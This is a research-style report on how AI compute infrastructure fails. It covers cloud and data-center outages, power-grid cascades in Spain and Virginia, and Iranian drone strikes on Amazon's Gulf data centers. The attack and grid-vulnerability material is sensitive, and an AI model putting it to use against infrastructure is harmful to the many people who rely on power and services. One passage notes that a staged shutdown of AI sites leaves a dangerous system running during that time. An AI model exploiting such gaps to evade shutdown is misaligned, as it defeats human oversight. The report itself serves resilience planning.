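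The messaging app Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. Some effects reached Amazon's customers in other regions. For about an hour and a half, users of its data warehouse, Redshift, couldn't run queries with one type of login anywhere in the world, because Redshift looked up user groups in Virginia. Amazon's support center moved to another region as planned, but then locked out legitimate users. It could have bypassed an account system that didn't respond, but this one returned incorrect responses.

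Customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, though they lagged behind. More zones within Virginia would not have helped, because the fault arose from an interaction between programs that Amazon had duplicated for safety. Amazon later switched off the Planner and Enactor worldwide, which suggests that its other regions had the same defect and had avoided the failure through lucky timing.

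### Daejeon, September 2025

The National Information Resources Service in Daejeon housed 647 of the South Korean government's information systems. A fire started in one of its server rooms at about 8:20 pm on September 26, according to BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) attributes the fire to a lithium-ion battery that overheated uncontrollably during its removal. The fire directly damaged 96 systems, and the other 551 also went offline.

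Lee (2025) reported in *South Korea's govt data-center fire destroys work files, exposes lack of backup* that a fire at a South Korean government data center disrupted the postal service, emergency calls and public warning systems. It also destroyed G-Drive, which held the work files of about 750,000 officials. The government considered the drive's 858 terabytes of data virtually unrecoverable, according to Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost*.

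Recovery took weeks. The government had restored 73 services by Monday afternoon, three days after the fire, and 110 systems by October 2. By October 23, the total had risen to 709 services, of which 450 were back, according to w.media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025).

Only 4.3% of the systems had a standby server that could take over immediately, and none of the 96 destroyed systems did, according to Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*. Another 2.9% had copies of their data but no standby server. The government had planned to pair Daejeon with a center in Gongju, but budget problems delayed this, according to Asia Business Daily's *Redundancy Not Implemented in Cloud Environment*.

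The lost files would have fitted on 36 hard drives of 24 terabytes each. For an AI company, the equivalent of G-Drive would be the model weights, which take up only about a terabyte for a trillion-parameter model. Every site that serves the model has a copy of the weights, so a fire at one site would probably destroy only chips.

### What larger samples show

Donnellan and colleagues work for the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers and surveys their operators. In its 2025 survey, half of the 754 operators who answered the question on outages reported having had one with some impact in the previous three years, down from 74% in 2020. About a tenth of those outages were serious or severe.

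The usual causes of outages differ between companies' own data centers and their outside suppliers. Power failures caused 45% of the latest impactful outages at respondents' own data centers, in a sample of 96. Among 59 respondents who had suffered a major outage at a cloud company or other supplier, 54% named software or configuration errors as one of the most common causes. Uptime also lists ten major outages from 2025. Three began with a physical failure at one facility (Daejeon, a telephone exchange in Cairo and a data center that serves financial markets), four with software or configuration problems, and three with ransomware.

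*Cloud Uptime Archive* (Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues, 2025) examines how far outages spread, using reports that Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud published on about 267 events in 2020. Configuration errors were the leading cause overall, and by a wide margin in outages that affected several regions. Outages within one region had more varied causes, including overload, failing machines and network faults. The two companies gave no cause for 122 of the events, so the true mix could be different. But cloud services also failed more often on weekdays, when engineers release new software, and hardware faults alone would not explain that pattern.

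These figures overrepresent outages that extra sites couldn't prevent, because a service that runs in several regions may survive a fire in one of them without anyone reporting an outage. They therefore don't show that extra sites are useless.

Two studies of Microsoft's AI services give a closer view of frontier compute. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) classified severe incidents between 2020 and early 2024. Configuration issues, code bugs and operating errors together caused 59% of them. Infrastructure problems caused 27%, mostly through faults such as worn-out chips rather than the loss of a site.

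*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examined 156 incidents from April to June 2025. About 60% were failures of the inference engine (the software that runs the model), and 20% were infrastructure failures. About 96% affected only one endpoint, the address through which customers reach a deployed model. But the sample includes no incidents from Microsoft's two most severe categories, so it is weak evidence about rare, widespread failures.

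### Failures that another site would have prevented

OpenAI had one outage of each kind within 15 days in December 2024. On December 11, engineers added monitoring software to all of the company's hundreds of server clusters. In the largest clusters, the new software overwhelmed the control plane, the software that directs work on the machines, and all OpenAI services failed or slowed down. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, engineers identified the cause within minutes, but they needed the control plane to remove the new software, and it was too overloaded to respond. Full recovery took more than four hours.

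On December 26, a single data center belonging to one of OpenAI's cloud suppliers lost power. More than 90% of requests to ChatGPT and several other products failed, and ChatGPT needed nearly eight hours to recover fully. OpenAI's *High error rates for ChatGPT, APIs, and Sora* explains that the affected region held databases that the services needed. Other regions had copies, but the supplier had to switch to them by hand. A map of AI chips would not have shown this weak point, because databases run on ordinary servers.

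| Outage | Cause | Would another site have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Daejeon, September 2025 | Battery fire | Yes, with current copies and standby servers |
| OpenAI, December 26, 2024 | Power failure at one data center | Yes, with faster failover to the existing copies |
| Northern Virginia, October 2025 | Software fault in one region | Only for services that could run without Virginia |
| OpenAI, December 11, 2024 | New software on every cluster | No |
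| OpenAI, June 2025 | Automatic update to AI servers | No, if the other site received the same update |

A regional blackout or a strike on a data center, like those in the Gulf, is the same kind of event as the fire and the power failure. The remedy for faulty updates is to change a few clusters at a time and wait between changes, which OpenAI promised to do after its December 11 outage. A company can do this within one campus, so protection against bad software depends more on how it runs its machines than on where they are.

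### The arithmetic of shared failures

In engineering, a common-cause failure is a fault that disables several supposedly independent parts. Suppose a company has five sites, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given period. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail in that period is 0.01^5, or 10^-10.

Now suppose that 5% of each site's failures come from faults that hit every site. The probability of such a fault is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. The probability that the remaining failures coincide by chance at all five sites is only 0.0095^5, or about 8 × 10^-11. The shared faults therefore make a total outage about five million times more likely than if all failures were independent.

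| Number of sites | All fail, independent failures | All fail, 5% shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 5.9 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 5.0 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 5.0 in 10,000 |

Even with shared failures, a second site makes a total outage 17 times less likely. Further sites add almost nothing unless the company also reduces those shared failures. The 5% figure is illustrative, and nobody has published a measured value for AI sites. The closest is perhaps from the study by Ranganathan and colleagues, in which 4% of incidents affected more than one endpoint, but endpoints are not sites, and the sample left out the worst incidents.

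### Spare capacity

Surviving sites can take over a lost site's work only if they have enough spare capacity. If *N* equal sites are fully loaded, each needs 1/(*N* − 1) more capacity to cover the loss of one other site. That is 100% more for two sites and 25% more for five. If the sites are unequal and the largest has a share *s* of total capacity, the others together need *s*/(1 − *s*) more capacity to cover its loss.

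| What fails | Share of the developer's compute | Extra capacity the rest would need |
|---|---|---|
| Both of xAI's Memphis sites, end of 2025 | 89% | about 810% |
| New Carlisle (Anthropic), end of 2025 | 42% | 72% |
| One of five equal sites | 20% | 25% |
| Abilene (OpenAI), end of 2025 | 14% | 16% |

Without a reserve, having more sites makes some shortage more likely, although each shortage is smaller. In the five-site example with 5% shared failures, the probability that at least one site fails is 4.7%. A 25% reserve covers the loss of one site, so users would notice only if two or more failed, and the probability of that is 0.14%. To have that reserve, a company whose work fills four sites like Stargate Abilene would need a fifth, which would cost about $31 billion.

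AI companies have a cheaper option because they can pause research and training and use those chips to serve customers. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training. Losing New Carlisle at the end of 2025 would have left Anthropic with 58% of its chips. If its split was similar to OpenAI's, that would have been enough for all its inference if it paused everything else. Copying the weights to those chips would take minutes. Setting up research machines to serve customers would be harder, and a company would be reluctant to pause research for months while it rebuilt a site.

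The outages of 2025 and 2026 suggest that companies have some reserve computing capacity but can't always use it quickly. On June 9, 2025, an automatic update disconnected many of OpenAI's AI servers from the network. OpenAI reported error rates of about 5% two hours later and about 35% at the peak, which lasted into the American morning. Rising demand could explain the increase, though more servers may also have failed. Full recovery took 15 hours. Engineers repaired the disconnected servers one group after another, and OpenAI didn't mention borrowing servers from research in its account of the outage.

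In January 2026, Anthropic ran short of compute for one model without losing any hardware. It had allocated the model too little and fixed the problem in under an hour and a half by adding servers, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2026), so it must have had chips available somewhere. In March, it ended a network fault by moving work to healthy machines, according to Pingoru's *Anthropic incident* (2026). On July 29, however, capacity errors affected all Claude models for nearly three hours, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors across all models* (2026).

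Failover was also rare in the Microsoft incidents that Chen and colleagues studied. Engineers resolved only 2.7% of them by redirecting traffic to healthy machines or another region, and 6.3% by adding capacity. This is partly because redirecting traffic doesn't fix a bug that is present everywhere.

Users can also switch to a rival company, but rivals sometimes fail together. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on September 3, 2026, and some users had trouble with Google's Gemini too (Kapoor, 2026, *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok down for several users globally*). The cause was unclear at the time. A shared supplier could have failed, or users leaving one service could have overloaded the others. Claude and Grok are no longer fully independent alternatives, because Anthropic now rents computers from SpaceXAI, which makes Grok.

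### When losing AI services would be a catastrophe

About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 165,000 a day, so an AI outage that killed 10,000 people in one day would raise the world's deaths that day by 6%. None of the outages above came close to that, including the one in Daejeon that disrupted emergency calls. Uptime lists injuries to staff there but no deaths. It reports deaths in the Cairo exchange fire but doesn't separate people killed by the fire from any who died because they couldn't reach emergency services.

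Financial losses are much more likely. In 2025, a ransomware attack shut down the carmaker Jaguar's factories for five weeks and cost an estimated £1.9 billion. A long outage at a major AI company could cost far more, because so many firms would lose some of the tools their staff use at the same time.

An outage could cause mass deaths only if many places used the same AI service for work that lives depend on within hours or days, such as dispatching ambulances or controlling a water supply. The staff who could take over would also have to be gone or out of practice. There is little public evidence that any country depends on AI to that extent, but dependence is growing. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) cites a survey of companies already using AI in which almost a quarter made at least moderate use of AI agents, and notes that governments are adopting AI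 for everything from administration to defense. Organizations may not know how exposed they are, since only 39% of the operators in Uptime's 2026 survey included systemic risk from outside suppliers in their risk assessments.

The length of an outage matters more than the number of users it affects. Hospitals and utilities can often improvise for a day, but doing so for a month would exhaust their staff and supplies. Losing a large site could reduce capacity for months, but a provider could ration what was left. Amazon did something similar in Virginia when it delayed background tasks to keep urgent ones running. At the end of 2025, the five largest sites had computing power equal to 27% of what the five leading American developers used. About half of the developers' computing power goes to inference, so even without all five sites they would have had more than enough for it, provided that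 they shared what was left.

A fault in shared software could disable all of that capacity at once, but engineers have so far fixed such faults within hours. An outage caused by a deliberate attack could last longer, as the ransomware cases show. The most plausible way for an AI outage to kill thousands is therefore an attack that disables many sites' shared software for weeks, in a country that no longer has people trained to do the work by hand.

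## What do power-grid failures show about clustered data centers?

Data centers with different owners, software and buildings may still share a power grid, so a blackout is a common-cause failure for every site that depends on that grid. Data centers can also destabilize the grid for everyone else if many in one area disconnect at the same moment.

### How a grid stays up

Grids store little electricity, so supply has to match demand from second to second. All the generators on a grid run at a shared frequency, 60 hertz (Hz, cycles per second) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. They slow down if demand exceeds supply and speed up if demand suddenly drops. Operators must also keep voltage within limits. Unlike frequency, which is nearly the same across a grid, voltage can be far too high in one county and normal in the next. Operators adjust voltage with reactive power, which flows back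 and forth in an alternating current without doing any work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby.

A local fault can spread because equipment disconnects to protect itself. When a line short-circuits, circuit breakers cut it off, and its power shifts to other lines. If one of those overloads, it disconnects too, which shifts more power onto the rest. Generators also disconnect when voltage or frequency goes outside their safe range. These disconnections can black out a country even when every device works as designed.

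To prevent such cascades, planners follow the N−1 rule, which requires the grid to keep working after the loss of any single element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. Operators therefore hold enough reserve to replace the largest generator. The largest American reactor, Grand Gulf in Mississippi, produces about 1,400 MW. European rules require the continental grid to hold reserves for a sudden loss of 3,000 MW of either supply or demand.

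| Element or event | Size |
|---|---|
| Largest American reactor | about 1,400 MW |
| Data centers that left the grid in Virginia, July 2024 | about 1,500 MW |
| Colossus 2, with average cooling and other overheads | about 1,600 MW |
| Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, planned | nearly 2,300 MW |
| European reserve requirement | 3,000 MW |
| Data centers that left the grid in Virginia, July 2026 | about 3,800 MW |
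| Peak demand of data centers around Loudoun County, Virginia | about 4,250 MW |

A gigawatt site is about as large as the biggest elements that grids already plan to lose, though a site with its own generators draws less than its full demand from the grid. Clusters are harder to plan for because planners, who prepare for the loss of one line under the N−1 rule, have usually assumed that customers elsewhere stay connected when that line fails.

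### The Iberian blackout

On April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power completely. An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found no single cause (*Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal*, 2026). The blackout was the first in Europe to result from a cascade of excessive voltage.

Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt (kV) network to run at up to 435 kV, which left little room before generators would disconnect. Portugal's limit was 420 kV. In the half hour before the blackout, operators damped swings in the flow of power with measures that also raised the voltage. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so they didn't respond to the rise, and some conventional plants absorbed less than they should have. Operators had to switch on shunt reactors, which also lower voltage,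 by hand. At 12:32 pm about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and there wasn't time to add the rest.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The peninsula falls out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

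The three large disconnections removed 2,010 MW of generation in 20 seconds, only two-thirds of the loss that Europe holds reserves to cover. But each generator that disconnected also stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage further and made others disconnect. Automatic systems cut off customers to restore the frequency, but this couldn't stop a cascade driven by rising voltage.

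Spain lost 25,638 MW and Portugal 5,900 MW, all of their demand at the time, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Restoration took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal. Spain's grid operator had power in every transmission substation by 4:00 am and had restored 99.95% of demand by 7:00 am (Red Eléctrica, 2025). The rest of Europe was unaffected except for a small area of France near the border, so a company with a second site in Germany could have kept that site running.

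Large data centers mostly kept running. The data center operator Equinix said its Spanish and Portuguese sites stayed fully operational on backup power, according to a trade report reposted by BeBeez. Internet traffic in Spain still fell to about 80% below the previous week's level, presumably because users and local networks had no power.

Backup power had limits even within a day. *Portugal and Spain blackout and its recovery* (Beck Peccoz, 2025) reports that small data centers went down over time. Operators had trouble getting diesel because fuel stations were closed and traffic jams blocked the roads. The Internet Society's *When the Lights Went Out* analyzed network connections and found that generators at one major data center began to fail hours into the blackout. Sites with their own generators looked independent but still relied on the same roads and fuel suppliers.

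Many AI chips have less protection than the servers that Equinix hosts. Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site has no backup generators for its AI chips, so a blackout like Spain's would shut them down until power returned. The loss to training would be small, since a 16-hour outage is 0.7% of a 100-day run. The effect on users would depend on whether the company had spare chips on another grid. Four of the five largest AI sites are on the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that covers most of North America east of the Rocky Mountains, and the fifth, Abilene, is on Texas's separate grid. No blackout has ever taken down the whole Eastern Interconnection, but sharing it makes the four sites less independent than their spread across states suggests.

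### The load losses in Virginia

Northern Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centers. At about 7 pm on July 10, 2024, a 230 kV line there short-circuited after a lightning arrester failed. Many line faults clear by themselves, so the line's controls automatically tried to reconnect it three times from each end. This caused six faults in 82 seconds, according to *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's grids. Each fault lasted less than 70 milliseconds, but local voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

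Data centers bridge such dips with an uninterruptible power supply, usually a bank of batteries, and return to the grid when the voltage recovers. But many of these sites also had a control that typically moved the facility to backup power after three dips in a minute and kept it there until someone reconnected it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand then left the grid and stayed off for hours. In all, the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand. All of it came from data centers, and utility equipment disconnected none of it.

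*A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026) puts the number of data centers involved at about 70. In February 2025, roughly 40 disconnected from the grid at the same time after another line fault. The grid operator PJM estimates that this loss was also about 1,500 MW, while NERC put it at 1,800 MW, according to Utility Dive.

A much larger loss followed on July 22, 2026. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents preliminary findings from PJM and Dominion, the local utility. A conductor pulled free of its sleeve on a line in Ashburn, apparently because the bolts had not been tightened properly and the sleeve overheated. Data centers using 2,970 MW switched to backup power during the first reconnection attempts. The drop in load raised the voltage, and 67 seconds later another 1,099 MW left the grid. The net loss was about 3,800 MW, slightly less than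 the two combined, perhaps because some sites had already returned.

Demand in Dominion's area fell by 22% in about a minute. The Eastern Interconnection's frequency rose to 60.092 Hz, and the disturbance was noticeable from Washington to Chicago, as McLaughlin reported for Reuters that day. PJM brought the imbalance between supply and demand back within its limit in nine minutes. The data centers returned within half an hour.

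The second wave resembles the start of the Iberian cascade. In both cases, equipment disconnected because the voltage was too high, which raised it further. Spain's grid could not correct the voltage quickly enough. In Virginia, some equipment that was raising the voltage disconnected automatically, nearby generators absorbed reactive power, and operators had time to make the remaining corrections.

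Frequency is a less urgent concern on a grid this large. If frequency rises in proportion to the lost demand, a sudden disconnection of all 10,000 MW of large computing sites in PJM's region would raise it by only about 0.24 Hz. The same loss would be much more serious in Texas, whose separate grid is far smaller.

Spreading data centers out would reduce the voltage problem, because a line fault lowers voltage mainly nearby. If the same data centers were in ten distant areas, one fault would probably disconnect only those in one area. The areas would need to be far apart. In July 2026, data centers disconnected in both Loudoun County and neighboring Prince William County, so splitting one campus between those counties would not have helped.

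### Warnings and new rules

On May 4, 2026, NERC asked grid companies to take the seven "essential actions" in its *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). One was to identify faults that could make many computing sites disconnect from the grid at the same time, and add them to the emergencies planners prepare for. In effect, this would extend the N−1 rule to cover how a cluster reacts to the loss of one line. Companies had to respond but faced no penalty for not taking the actions.

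NERC was also concerned about rapid swings in demand. Its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports large reductions and oscillations that left operators "little or no room for real-time responses". Synchronous training can cause such swings because thousands of chips switch at the same time between computing and exchanging results.

Binding rules for computing sites are being introduced slowly. Six days before the July 2026 event, federal regulators ordered NERC to file its first standards for these sites by the end of the year. PJM expects ride-through requirements, which make sites stay connected through voltage dips, to follow in 2027. In November, PJM (2026) proposed its own ride-through rules for sites of 50 MW or more, to take effect on January 16, 2027. Existing sites would have a year to comply. Texas has had ride-through rules since August.

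Data centers protect their equipment by disconnecting from the grid and switching to batteries. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who designs data center power systems at Amazon, argues that companies copied the same designs from campus to campus, so their sites disconnect together. Switching to batteries costs an operator almost nothing, while a failed rack costs a lot, so each operator has good reason to disconnect early, even though this strains the grid.

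None of the three Virginia events caused a blackout. If a later event did, it would mostly endanger the grid's other customers, since data centers can keep running on backup power. Texas's health department attributed 246 deaths to the winter storm of February 2021, which left millions without power, many of them for days. A blackout would probably have to last much longer, or affect a far larger area, to kill many thousands. That could happen if it damaged equipment that takes months to replace, but none of the Virginia events caused such damage on a large scale.

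### How common are very large blackouts?

Carreras, Newman, Dobson and colleagues (2004), in *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts*, analyzed 427 North American blackouts from 1984 to 1998. They found that the frequency of large blackouts falls roughly as a power of their size, much more slowly than in a normal distribution.

Suppose, for illustration, that blackouts of at least 1,000 MW happen once a year and that frequency is inversely proportional to size. Blackouts of at least 10,000 MW would then happen once a decade, and ones at least as large as Iberia's about once in 30 years. If blackout sizes instead followed a normal distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 1,000 MW, a 10,000 MW blackout would be nine standard deviations above the mean and would practically never happen.

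Cascades are one reason for the difference, since each failure makes the next more likely. Carreras and colleagues also suggest that grids tend to drift toward their limits, as growing demand uses up spare capacity until a blackout leads utilities to add more. This explanation fits the data, but others would too. The pattern must also stop at some size, because a blackout can't be larger than its grid.

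The statistics apply to data centers as customers of the grid. A company that treats power failures at its sites as independent will underestimate the chance of losing several sites in one region. But the data cover blackouts, not data center failures, and come from before single customers used a gigawatt, so they can't be used to estimate the odds that a computing cluster will cause a blackout.

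Data centers are now quickly using up spare capacity. The grid operator PJM forecasts that large computing sites will add up to 30,000 MW of demand by 2030. In the worst case of a study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator, PJM's region would have supply shortfalls on more than 13 days a year, over 100 times its planning standard, as DiGangi (2026) reported in *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues*. These shortfalls would leave less margin for other faults, but they would not mean 13 regional blackouts, because operators usually respond to a shortfall by cutting off some customers in turn.

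*Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani, Paul and colleagues, 2010) models a different kind of cascade, in which failures spread between two networks that depend on each other. Its example is Italy's 2003 blackout, which involved power stations and the communication network that controlled them. The simplest version of the model has two randomly connected networks. Each node depends on one partner in the other network and fails if that partner fails or if it loses contact with the main connected part of its own network.

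If a fraction *p* of one network's nodes survives the initial damage and each node has *k* links on average, the fraction *x* that still works at the end is given by

x = p(1 − e^(−kx))².

With four links per node, a single network keeps a connected core until it has lost 75% of its nodes, and the core shrinks gradually to nothing. Two interdependent networks collapse after losing only 39%, when the share of nodes still working drops abruptly from 31% to zero.

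Buldyrev's model assumes that a node fails as soon as its partner does, which poorly describes a data center with hours of backup fuel. Dependence also mostly runs one way, because the grid doesn't yet need AI sites to work. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017) found that models with more realistic power flows gave quite different results, and that connecting a grid to a communication network usually made the grid less vulnerable. Buldyrev's result would become more relevant if grid operators came to rely on AI models that ran only at sites on the same grid.

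### Where new sites would strain the grid

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, tried to forecast which regions will come under the most strain. They gave company reports, policy documents and news articles to a language model, GPT-4o-mini, and asked it where six large technology companies would build data centers by 2030. They then estimated how much electricity the sites would use and divided each region's total by its projected supply to get what they call a power stress index.

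The six companies' data centers used about 118 terawatt-hours in 2024 and would use between 239 and 295 in 2030. Fewer than ten regions would account for nearly two-thirds of the demand.

| Region | Power stress index in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Ireland | nearly 0.5 |
| Oregon | above 0.25 |
| Virginia, Nebraska, Washington | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Texas, Japan, Australia | below 0.10 |

These figures are a weak guide to where blackouts will happen. The index doesn't simulate a fault, account for electricity from neighboring regions or distinguish an ordinary hour from the yearly peak. The siting forecast is also questionable. Its formula can produce negative probabilities because it multiplies by a score, from −1 to 1, for how positive the documents sound. The researchers checked their global total against an international forecast, but that doesn't test whether they put the demand in the right places.

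The estimate for Virginia is at least plausible, since Dominion says its data center load already equals 27% of its previous record peak. Texas looks safe on the index because it generates so much electricity, but the index leaves out the size of the grid. Texas has a small, separate grid, so a sudden loss of demand would move the frequency further there than in Virginia.

### On-site power and flexible demand

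A site that generates all its own power and has no grid connection can't lose power in a regional blackout or cause one, but it needs spare generators. A 1,000 MW campus with exactly 20 gas turbines of 50 MW, each out of service 5% of the time, would have full power only 36% of the time. To match the 99.99% availability of the grid supply at Fairwater Atlanta, it would need 27 turbines, 35% more. This assumes the turbines fail independently, but a broken gas pipeline would stop all 27.

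Many data center developers will want both a grid connection and their own power stations. Having both protects a site against more kinds of failure, but a failure at the site can then become a problem for the grid. If the generators on a gigawatt campus failed and its demand moved to the grid at once, grid operators would face something like the loss of a large nuclear reactor.

Flexible demand means using less grid power when supplies are short. During a heat wave in early July 2026, a federal order let utilities order data centers with backup generators off the grid as a last resort, according to S&P Global. Sites had to be ready to switch within 15 minutes. Business Insider's *Dark smoke rose above a Virginia data center* described one data center in Ashburn that ran its diesel generators over the holiday weekend under a PJM program to reduce demand. Less than three weeks later, data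 centers around Ashburn made the same switch without warning and added to the grid's problems.

AI companies can pause a training run or send users' requests to another region, which is cleaner than burning diesel but causes some delay. These measures can relieve a power shortage that operators see coming, but they can't stop a cascade that takes seconds. To help stop one, data centers need to stay connected through brief voltage dips and return to the grid gradually. Changing data centers' settings is much cheaper than moving them, though Savalia warns that some existing equipment can't ride through such dips.

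An emergency shutdown of AI sites would need similar care. If a government ordered every large site in northern Virginia to stop in the same minute, the grid could lose more demand than it did in July 2026. Grid operators could prepare for a staged 15-minute shutdown, but a dangerous AI system would keep running at some sites during that time.

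## How exposed are large sites to physical attack?

An attacker can hit several sites in the same night, whereas an accident usually disables only one. Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers in the Persian Gulf region in March 2026 provide the best evidence of how such an attack affects data centers.

### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers

Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centers the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28. Drones hit two facilities in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) directly, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon's status updates, archived in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), describe structural damage, lost power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. Amazon first reported that "objects" had struck its infrastructure and took nearly 36 hours to confirm that they were drones, according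 to The Stack.

The strikes impaired two of the UAE region's three availability zones and one zone in Bahrain. Later in March, Amazon reported a second disruption in Bahrain and linked it to nearby drone activity, but did not confirm direct damage, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026). MongoDB, a database company that runs its service on Amazon's cloud, reported in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that by April 1 its customers' databases in Bahrain had stopped working, and that customers could neither move them elsewhere nor restore them from backups.

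Amazon's estimates of the recovery time grew from hours to months. 404 Media reported the first two estimates, and Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported the April estimate.

| Date in 2026 | What Amazon expected or announced |
|---|---|
| First estimate | Several hours |
| March 2 | At least a day |
| March 3 | A "prolonged" recovery |
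| April 30 | Several months |
| September 15 | Permanent loss of data held only in Bahrain or only in one UAE zone |

In September, Amazon was still trying to restore the other two UAE zones, including the one that had worked almost normally just after the strikes (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026). It promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. The company had "exhausted every option" for recovering data there, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026).

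Amazon has not published how much data its customers lost or how many customers were affected, according to CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* (2026). Most customers resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. EnterpriseAM, a news publisher that used the UAE region, was back online within days but had to restore missing data by hand from its own computers.

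Three large Emirati banks reported outages, and the ride-hailing and delivery app Careem went down. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, explains that some customers had working cloud regions to move to but couldn't legally use them. Data residency rules require many banks, hospitals and government agencies to keep their data inside the country, which in effect banned the backups that would have helped most.

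Amazon also lost money, though the details are less certain. *Amazon loses $150M after drones hit its data centers* (Yahoo Finance, citing Forbes) reported that credits to customers cost the company about $150 million and that insurance didn't cover the damage.

### Why the backup zones failed

Availability zones (AZs) protect customers against faults that affect one zone at a time, but an air attack can disable every zone within its reach. Amazon acknowledged that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand."

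Losing two zones can also stop services whose data survives in the third. Many databases keep three copies of their data and accept changes only while a majority are in contact. If two are lost, the third may be intact but can't safely accept changes. MongoDB therefore advised customers to add machines in another region, which could restore a majority. Amazon had to modify its storage software to work with the equipment it had left.

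Placing the zones farther apart would have helped only if some of them had been outside the war. Bahrain is a separate country more than 400 km from Abu Dhabi, yet the same Iranian campaign damaged both regions. Keeping backups in Bahrain would have given a customer in the UAE little protection against these attacks, though it would have worked well against a fire.

It is unclear whether Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain achieved any military purpose. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the American military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence tasks. An Iranian news agency said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain facility to learn what part such centers played in the enemy's military work. Amazon declined to comment on this, and there is no public evidence that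 the strikes interrupted any military computing.

### The threat to Stargate UAE

On April 3, Iran's Revolutionary Guard released a video about Stargate UAE, the campus OpenAI and its partners were planning in Abu Dhabi. The video zoomed in on an apparently empty patch of desert on a map, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google". It then showed the site in night vision.

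Iran threatened to retaliate against the Stargate UAE campus if the United States attacked Iranian power plants, according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026). The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) presented the phrase "complete and utter annihilation" as a threat to the campus. In TechSpot's account, the spokesman applied it to a much longer list of targets, including power plants and communications facilities belonging to Israel and to companies with American shareholders. Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026) warned on April 9, after a ceasefire had begun, that the site remained a potential target.

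The threat may have delayed the project even without an attack. The partners had planned 1 GW of capacity, with the first 200 MW due in 2026, but OpenAI still had not signed a lease by September, according to *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), a Wall Street Journal story reposted by the forum user BenLurkin. The story doesn't show that the threat caused the delay. If it did, Iran has held up one of the largest AI sites planned outside the United States with a video that cost it almost nothing.

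### Assessments of American sites

A foreign air force would have much more trouble reaching Ohio than Bahrain. The Gulf strikes are therefore poor evidence of how likely an attack on an American site is, though they are good evidence of how long a damaged site stays offline. Assessments of American sites focus more on sabotage and have less evidence to draw on.

The best-known estimate, from the consultancy Gladstone AI, is that a $20,000 attack could disable a $2 billion data center for six to twelve months (Harris and Harris, 2025, *America's Superintelligence Project*). Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals and data center executives, and toured large data centers with former special forces operators. However, they don't name the people they quote and redacted parts of the public version, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

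The Gulf strikes make the estimated length of the outage plausible, because the damaged facilities were still mostly offline after six months. They don't support the estimated cost of an attack, because Iran was using a national arsenal in a war. A $2 billion data center also costs about a fifteenth as much as Stargate Abilene, and an attack that disabled one building might leave most of a large campus running.

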